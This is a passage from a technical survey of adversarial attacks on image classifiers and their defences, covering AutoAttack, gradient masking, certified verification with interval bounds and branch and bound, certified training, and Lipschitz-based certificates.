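where the maximum is over all classes k other than y, and Z_first and Z_third are the largest and third-largest logits. An added constant cancels in both differences, and a common factor cancels in the ratio, so neither affects the loss, just as neither affects the label. If y has the largest logit, the loss is between −1 and 0. If another class does, the loss is positive.

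In the running example, the logits (5, 3, 0) give a loss of −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. The logits (50, 30, 0) and (500, 300, 0) give the same loss. The gradient at (1, 1) is (−0.28, 0.28) at all three scales, so the attack always starts in the right direction. The denominator also steers the search towards inputs where the two leading classes are close together and the third is far behind.

Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, changes neither the label nor the DLR loss. Cubing every logit also preserves the label, because the logits stay in the same order, but it turns (5, 3, 0) into (125, 27, 0) and changes the loss from −0.4 to −0.78. A defender could therefore still use a nonlinear function to distort the scores.

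For targeted attacks, Croce and Hein replace the numerator with Z_y − Z_t, where t is the target class, and replace Z_third with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, the loss would always be −1 when y had the largest logit and t the third-largest, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual networks, the margin loss did up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. DLR's main advantage is therefore that it avoids the worst failures. In a later comparison on 30 networks, however, the margin loss beat DLR every time, usually by less than one point.

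### AutoAttack

Even a well-designed loss can fail on some networks, so Croce and Hein combined four different attacks into AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps;
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, run against the nine most likely wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, run against the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the scores and makes up to 5,000 queries.

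An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks' settings are fixed, so researchers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences that used no randomness. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. AutoAttack also found a lower robust accuracy than reported for all nine randomised defences tested.

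One CIFAR-10 network shows why using a variety of attacks matters. Its accuracy was 93.52% without an attack, 89.48% after Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, and 0% after the targeted DLR attack. Square Attack, which has no access to the weights, reduced it to 35.82%. On another network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than any attack that used gradients. Across all the networks without randomness, the targeted DLR attack was at most 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

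### How rounding error spoils a gradient

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which scale of the logits does the least harm. Suppose an attacker multiplies the logits by c before computing the cross-entropy. While the label is still correct, the useful part of the gradient is

c(1 − p) · ∇(Z_second − Z_first),

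where p is the leading class's probability after the multiplication. They assume that the rounding error can be as large as a fixed amount, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. The relative error is then smallest when c(1 − p) is largest. If c is too small, the factor c makes this product small. If c is too large, p approaches 1 and 1 − p vanishes.

At (1, 1) in the running example, c(1 − p) is 0.124 for c = 1 and 2×10⁻⁸ for c = 10. Its maximum is about 0.156, at c = 0.56. Yu and colleagues recalculate the best c before every step of the attack. An earlier version of their method divided the logits by the gap between the two largest, which gives c = 0.5 here and a value of 0.155, leaving little room for improvement. On their 30 networks, the new method never gained more than 0.2 percentage points over the old one.

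The gain over plain cross-entropy was sometimes large. On the saturated CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein had also tested, accuracy under PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled version. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested with an L∞ limit, rescaling lowered the measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points.

Yu and colleagues attribute these improvements to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the saturated network but less so for the others, because rescaling would change the gradient even without rounding errors. The larger the logits, the more the cross-entropy gradient concentrates on the strongest wrong class rather than spreading over all of them, and this alone can change which attacks succeed. Running the unscaled attack with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two causes.

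### Masked gradients outside the softmax

Gradient masking occurs when gradient-based attacks fail on a model that still has adversarial examples. Saturation is one cause, but a defence can also spoil the gradient at the input or inside the network. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

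They found three ways in which the defences spoiled the gradient, and had an answer to each:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step is meant to clean up an image and returns nearly the same image, the approximation can simply be "no change".
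- Others make random choices, so a gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Others feed an input through many rounds of computation, which makes the gradient explode or vanish. The attacker rewrites the problem in different variables or uses an approximation to bypass those rounds.

The table shows four of the broken defences.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
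|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Move the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

In the first defence, a ten-level code turns a brightness of 0.66 into 1111110000. The designers combined this code with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. The designers of the random-resizing defence had considered an attack that averages over many random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

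These defences did more than rescale the scores. Processing the image with a step g before classifying it replaces the label C(x) with C(g(x)). This new map from inputs to labels could have had fewer adversarial examples, and it took attacks to show that little or nothing had been gained. The partly broken defence, which rebuilds each handwritten digit with a second network, kept 55% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the two defences that did not mask their gradients, one of which was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

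They list five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

The running example shows two of these signs. With the logits multiplied by 100, the attack stays at (1, 1), so it fails at any limit. With the logits multiplied by 10, it fails at a limit of 0.6, although one in 54 random points within that limit has the wrong label. The signs do not catch every case, but they take little effort to check. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, checks for the second sign with a threshold of 0.15 on the difference between white-box and black-box results.

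### What hiding the scores achieves

A defender can also hide the scores by rounding the probabilities or returning only the label. A very confident classifier can have the same effect unintentionally. If the example classifier's logits are multiplied by 10, its probabilities at (1, 1) are 1.000, 0.000 and 0.000 to three decimal places, and they stay the same after a small step in any direction. An attacker therefore learns no more from nearby queries than from the label alone.

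Exact scores make the attack easy in the running example because the attacker can compute the margin from them. Queries at (1, 1), (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) give margins of 2, 2.3 and 1.9, so the margin rises by 3 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1 per unit of x₂. The attacker therefore has the whole gradient after three queries.

An attacker who sees only labels can find the same direction by locating the boundary. Suppose the attacker knows that (0, 1) and (1, 4) have label 2. Querying the midpoint between (1, 1) and (0, 1) shows which half contains the boundary, and ten halvings locate it to within 0.001, near (1/3, 1). Twelve more halvings between (1, 1) and (1, 4) locate a second boundary point near (1, 3). The line through these points is x₂ = 3x₁, the true boundary. This takes 22 queries instead of three.

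A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. On a linear classifier, the first method would need 3,073 queries and the second about 31,000, at ten halvings for each boundary point. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, they would need about 150,000 and 1.5 million. An attacker can often succeed with fewer queries than these simple methods use, because a rough estimate of the direction is enough. Lowd and Meek had already proved in 2005 that labels alone can be enough to attack a linear classifier.

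Square Attack shows how much an attacker can reduce the accuracy of real networks using only their scores. Croce and Hein limited the attack to 5,000 queries per image. The table compares the networks' accuracy under Square Attack with their accuracy under AutoAttack, which also uses gradients.

| Network | No attack | Scores only | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
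| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 network tested | 89.69% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Adversarially trained ImageNet network | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

Hiding the weights made almost no difference on MNIST, but it kept accuracy 7 to 9 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 19 points higher on ImageNet. An attacker with more queries might close some of this gap.

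Hiding the scores as well means an attack needs more queries, which is useful if the defender can limit or monitor them. A service that blocks an account after 1,000 suspicious queries could stop an attack that needs 31,000. Athalye and colleagues object to threat models that limit the attacker's computing power, because a classifier is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. A query limit is different if the defender can enforce it, although attackers may be able to spread queries over many accounts. The protection comes from the limit, and the classifier has as many adversarial examples as before.

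Secrecy does little against a transfer attack, in which the attacker searches for adversarial examples entirely on another network. Carlini and Wagner transferred examples to distilled networks without querying those networks during the search. They also cite earlier work in which attackers trained a substitute network on a hidden model's answers and attacked the substitute. For the defence that encodes pixels as ones and zeros, examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack had left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend that a threat model state whether the attacker can query the model and whether the answers include logits or only the top label. They think it should always grant the attacker queries and knowledge of the network's design and training method.

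### Current practice and results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also accepts results from adaptive attacks. It restricts the kinds of model it admits because a fixed set of attacks is reliable only if the defence doesn't disable them. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks but were later weakened by stronger or better-tuned ones. AutoAttack makes it harder to overestimate a defence in this way, but it cannot rule out a better attack.

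*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model in each category, with the best result from Croce and Hein's 2020 tests for comparison.

| Images and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best in the 2020 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L∞ | 93.6% | 75.28% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in L2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 72.91% |
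| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in L∞ | 75.13% | 44.78% | 28.42% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in L∞ | 78.80% | 62.12% | 27.6% |

The rise on ImageNet is partly due to the small 2020 sample, which included only one network in that category. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The leaderboard contained nothing newer than 2024, possibly because researchers had stopped submitting models rather than stopped making progress.

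Even the leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about a quarter of test images under changes of at most 8/255. RobustBench models are also less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the L∞ limit and 8.5 on ImageNet.

An average over test images can also hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller looked for these by planting "canaries" in the training data. They took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images they expected to be closest to a decision boundary and replaced each label with the most likely wrong one. They then trained a network using Mądry and colleagues' method and perturbed the canaries it had learned, trying to make it predict their original labels. This worked for 91.10% of them at a perturbation limit of 8/255, while an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images.

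The two percentages measure different things. The canaries had deliberately wrong labels, and the attack only had to restore the label that similar training images still supported. The experiment shows that adversarial training can leave some learned labels very fragile, but it does not show that 91% of any group of ordinary images is vulnerable.

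## Proving that the true class keeps the highest logit

Even a strong attack can miss an adversarial example. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which PGD failed to change a network's label for a handwritten eight, despite taking 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit, 0.1 in L∞, that made the network label the image a two. On other images, an exhaustive search can prove that no such change exists.

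### The smallest logit difference

The classifier gives the true label y throughout the perturbation set if, for every other class j,

min [Z_y(x + v) − Z_j(x + v)] > 0, with the minimum over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker tries to minimize the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. To prove that the true class keeps the highest logit, the defender needs only a lower bound above zero on that margin, not its exact minimum.

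The proof can ignore the softmax because it keeps the logits in the same order. Including it would add a nonlinear step to analyse without changing which class ranks highest. The softmax would matter only if the defender wanted to guarantee the confidence as well as the label.

Each wrong class has its own inequality, so a defender can prove only those that prevent the more harmful errors. Zhang and Evans (2018) do this in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, where they train networks to rule out the more harmful changes of label. They point out, for example, that labelling a malicious program harmless is worse than labelling a harmless program malicious.

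### Verifiers and certified accuracy

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a limit ε on how far the input may change, and tries to prove that no change within that limit alters the label. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", but is usually much faster.

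A certificate is a computed guarantee that the label at x stays the same within a stated distance, the certified radius. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can find this radius by bisection, trying one value of ε after another. They also stress that a certificate guarantees a stable label, which may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at ε. For a sound verifier,

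certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network's robust accuracy on the images tested must lie between these two figures.

They trained this network using a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. The teacher had higher accuracy under AutoAttack, at 72.41%, but their verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. They put the teacher's certified accuracy at about zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that estimate, since they could easily occur even if the verifier could verify a fifth of all images. But they show that a network can resist attacks well and still be very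 hard to verify.

### Exact verification by cases

Most of the networks in this research use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off). The other operations are mostly linear, so once every unit's state is fixed, each logit difference is a linear function of the input. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find its minimum.

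A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and two classes, with

Z_y − Z_j = 0.6 − h₁ + 2h₂.

The original input is 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 1 in either direction. The table lists the possible cases.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs | Logit difference | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 − x | 0.1 |
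| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | x − 0.4 | 0.1 |

The fourth combination is impossible, because h₂ is on only if x is above 0.5, and then h₁ is on too. The smallest difference is 0.1, so the network is robust at this input.

A verifier can leave the case-by-case search to a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a unit has input s and output h, and that s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier introduces a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and requires

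h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ ua, h ≤ s − l(1 − a).

These inequalities force h to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal s when a = 1. A unit that stays on or stays off throughout the perturbation set does not need the variable a.

With n undecided units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for simple properties of ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly whenever one exists. Such a method would also quickly solve many other hard problems.

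Verification is difficult because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let each input between 0 and 1 stand for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are false and c is true. In that case ReLU(c − a − b) is 1, and for every other combination of true and false it is 0. To penalise values between true and false, the network can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which can reach zero only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays above zero could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

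Katz and colleagues made the search practical for small networks with Reluplex, which postpones the choice between on and off for each ReLU. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that with the obvious method, the number of calls to the linear solver may grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Reluplex instead keeps a tentative value for every variable, lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only when it has to.

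They used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a proof could in principle have to cover 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, cases. Earlier tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Some of the original proofs took days. Three tools have since solved all 186 standard problems on these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

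### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is much cheaper because it tracks only a lowest and highest possible value for each unit. For a limit of ε in L∞, Gowal and colleagues compute these as follows:

1. Give each input coordinate the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, replace the vector of interval centres μ by Wμ + b and the vector of half-widths r by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
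3. At a ReLU layer, apply the ReLU to both ends of each interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the logits.

This takes about as much work as running the network twice. The method is sound because the intervals always contain every value the units can take, but they also allow combinations of values that no input produces. In the tiny network, h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so the method gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4 on the logit difference. No input reaches this bound, because h₁ = 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ = 0 only when x is at most 0.5. The network is robust, but interval bounds cannot prove it because the lower bound is negative.

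The same problem can arise at the last layer, where it is easy to avoid. In the running example, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0, and the point (1, 1) belongs to class 1. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, Z₁ is at least 5 − 5ε and Z₂ is at most 3 + 3ε. Comparing these bounds gives

Z₁ − Z₂ ≥ 2 − 8ε,

which certifies the point only for ε below 0.25. However, Z₁ is lowest when both coordinates fall, and Z₂ is highest when both rise, which cannot happen at the same time. Subtracting the logits before bounding them gives

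Z₁ − Z₂ = 3x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2 − 4ε,

which is positive for every ε below 0.5. Class 3 cannot win until ε reaches 1, so the certified radius is 0.5, the exact minimum distance.

A verifier should therefore merge the last linear layer with the subtraction and bound each logit difference directly, as Gowal and colleagues do. This bound is never worse than one from separate logit bounds, because the absolute value of a difference between two weights is at most the sum of their absolute values. In the running example, the absolute values add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8 for the separate logits, but only 3 + 1 = 4 for the difference. The bound on the difference is exact because this example has no hidden layers. In the tiny network, the bound of −0.4 was also on the logit difference, and its slack came from the hidden units.

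### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear relaxation reduces this slack by keeping track of how each unit depends on its input. For a ReLU with input s between l and u, Zhang and Evans use three inequalities from earlier work by Wong and Kolter:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph of the ReLU. Letting the whole-number variable a take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same triangle. The cases no longer have to be checked separately, and a single linear program gives a lower bound on the logit difference.

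In the tiny network, the triangle for h₁ gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The lowest logit difference this bound allows is −0.15, at x = 0.5. This is better than −0.4, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove that the true class keeps the highest logit.

A full linear program is too slow for large networks, so the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each undecided unit from below with a single line, h ≥ αs, where the slope α is between 0 and 1. It then works backwards through the layers to express the logit difference in terms of the input, and adjusts the slopes to raise the bound. In the tiny network, a slope of 0 for h₂ gives a lower bound of −0.4, and a slope of 1/4 gives −0.15, the same as the linear program's.

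Branch and bound can remove the remaining slack. If the bound is negative, the verifier picks an undecided unit and considers its on and off states separately. In the tiny network, if h₁ is off, then h₂ is off too and the difference is 0.6. If h₁ is on, it equals x exactly, and a slope of 1/2 for h₂ gives a lower bound of 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is finished without splitting on h₂. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting any case it cannot settle. The method is complete because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that Reluplex is also a branch-and-bound method.

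The running time depends heavily on how many units are undecided, and this number can differ between two networks that compute the same function. ReluSplitter, a program that supplied problems for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network to have more undecided units. The network's outputs don't change, but its properties become harder to prove.

### Training on worst-case logits

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the bounds in the training loss. The simplest version takes the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest possible logit for every other class, and computes the cross-entropy from these worst-case logits. One input may not produce all of these logits, so this cross-entropy is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Adversarial training with PGD instead uses a lower bound on that loss.

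In the running example with ε = 0.3, the worst-case logits at (1, 1) are (3.5, 3.9, 0). The table compares their cross-entropy with three other values.

| Quantity | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Loss at the original input | 0.13 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.38 |
| Upper bound from logit differences | 0.39 |
| Upper bound from separate logits | 0.93 |

A worst-case cross-entropy below log 2, about 0.69, rules out any error. The bound from logit differences therefore proves that the point is robust at 0.3, but the bound from separate logits does not.

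Gowal and colleagues found that training on interval bounds from the start was unstable, so they began with ordinary cross-entropy and ε = 0, then gradually raised ε and gave more weight to the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they reached 6.13% at 1/255, which is low but well above the 0.1% expected from always predicting the same class.

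Interval bounds are looser than linear ones, yet training on them usually produces networks with higher certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the network adapting during training until its interval bounds are tight. Melis and colleagues cite later work that supports this explanation, and other work that found tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. Very loose bounds can still cause problems early in training, so CROWN-IBP, a method described in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), mixes in linear bounds at the start.

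Training only on interval bounds also restricts the network so much that ordinary accuracy suffers. Newer methods combine them with attacks:

- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss under PGD and the loss on worst-case logits.
- SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an input that PGD has found.
- AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD part of MTL-IBP. The network learns to give attacked images the probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the originals.

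These losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds, but this doesn't weaken the final certificates, which come from a verifier after training. The weight on the interval bounds has to be chosen carefully. When Melis and colleagues reduced it on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply.

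### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned several of these methods with an automatic search in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). The table gives the highest certified accuracy found in their main results, the results of Melis and colleagues, or the competition report. All the networks are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks, and the limits are measured in the L∞ norm.

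| Images and limit | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Interval bounds | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

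Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos conclude that progress at larger limits has stalled. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best figure is less than four percentage points above the 32.04% reached in 2018, and plain interval training reaches 35.35% when well tuned. A different kind of network, built to have a known Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39% at this limit.

The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than twice the certified accuracy in the table. The gap exists because the AD-CERT network is less robust, not because verifiers are weak. AutoAttack reduces the network's accuracy to 36.69%, so even a perfect verifier could add less than one point to its certified 35.84%. The RobustBench model comes from a different training method and design, but AD-CERT's teacher, which has the same seven layers as the network, also did better, with 73.55% ordinary accuracy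 and 41.99% under attack. Making the network provable lowered ordinary accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by five.

Some of the certified figures probably overestimate performance on new images. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos followed the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings using separate images on CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

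Certified accuracy can also underestimate robust accuracy, because it counts an image as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Ladner and colleagues report that 6.58% of the checks on the network in the table were unfinished after 1,000 seconds, so its robust accuracy could be from 66.04% to 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of its checks were unfinished, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

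### The verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, and the regular track had 16 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points. Verifiers can contain bugs, so a wrong answer lost 150 points.

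α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then linear bounds, with no branching, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Branch and bound and other refinements therefore matter much more for proofs than for attacks.

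The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
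| Certified networks, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, 1/255 to 8/255 | not stated | 60 | 38 |

These shares are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of several sets deliberately chose hard problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that basic linear bounds could settle. α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 problems on certified networks in a 1,000-second run.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most of its units' states fixed. In the transformer problems, every pixel can change, and transformers contain other nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers had removed most images with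 known adversarial examples from this set, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed.

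## Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

A complete verifier can take minutes on one image because it has to analyze how the network behaves around that image. A certificate takes far less computation if the network's designer knows in advance how fast the logits can change. Suppose that moving the input by some distance never moves the logits by more than L times that distance. The smallest such L is the network's Lipschitz constant. One run of the network gives the margin, which together with L gives a certified radius.

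### From a margin to a radius

Measure changes to both the input and the logits in L2, and let v be the attacker's change to an input x with true class y. The argument has four steps:

1. The change moves the logits by u = Z(x + v) − Z(x), and the size of u is at most L‖v‖.
2. The lead of y over a wrong class j changes by u_y − u_j, so it falls by at most |u_y| + |u_j|.
3. Because u_y² + u_j² is at most (L‖v‖)², the sum |u_y| + |u_j| is largest when both terms equal L‖v‖/√2. The sum is then √2·L‖v‖.
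4. This holds for every wrong class, so M(x + v, y) ≥ M(x, y) − √2·L‖v‖.

The margin therefore stays positive, and the label stays the same, for every change smaller than

M(x, y) / (√2·L).

The √2 is there because two logits can move at once. A change of size 1 reduces the true class's lead by 1 if it only lowers that class's logit, but by 1.41 if it lowers that logit by 0.71 and raises a rival's by 0.71. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave this proof. With L∞ in place of L2 throughout, both logits can move by the full L‖v‖, so the √2 becomes 2.

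In the running example, the logits are 4x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂ and 0. Their Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix, about 4.41. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The margin at (1, 1) is 2, so the certified radius is 2/(1.41 × 4.41), or about 0.32. The true distance to the boundary is 0.63, almost twice the certified radius.

The gap arises because the logits change fastest in a direction where those of classes 1 and 2 rise together. The formula allows for the two logits to move apart at that speed, but no change to the input can make them do so. As with interval bounds, it is better to bound the lead of class 1 over class 2 directly. This lead is 3x₁ − x₂, which changes by at most √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 per unit of distance. Dividing 2 by 3.16 gives 0.63, the exact answer.

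Multiplying every logit by 10 raises the margin to 20, L to 44.1 and the constant for the pair of classes to 31.6. Both radii stay the same, as they should, because no boundary has moved.

### Local and global constants

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already bounded the lead for each pair of classes, but only near the input. Let G_j(R) be the largest L2 size that the gradient of Z_y − Z_j reaches within distance R of x. The label cannot change within the smaller of R and

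min [Z_y(x) − Z_j(x)] / G_j(R), with the minimum over all classes j other than y.

The defender can choose the R that gives the largest bound. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the bound is exact. For changes measured in L∞, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its components. In the running example, the bound is 2/(3 + 1) = 0.5, the L∞ distance found earlier.

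Hein and Andriushchenko objected to global constants because an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat within each class and change sharply between classes. The sharp changes alone would then determine the global constant, even for inputs far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko's local constants were up to eight times smaller than global ones, but they worked out the local bound only for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and the computation required grows quickly with depth.

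Leino and colleagues replied by proving that if local constants can certify a finite set of inputs for one classifier, then another classifier gives those inputs the same labels and certifies all of them with a single global constant. The second classifier's score rises steadily with distance from the boundary, so no sharp changes inflate the constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a classifier.

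### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which makes the true class about 27,000 times as probable as its nearest rival. Yet an L2 change of about 0.07 reduced this margin to zero. The other network was 1-Lipschitz (L is at most 1) and had a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin was only about 0.34, so its true class was about 1.4 times as probable as the runner-up. Although the second network looked far less confident, fooling it on this image provably requires a change more than three times as large.

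### Building a network with a known constant

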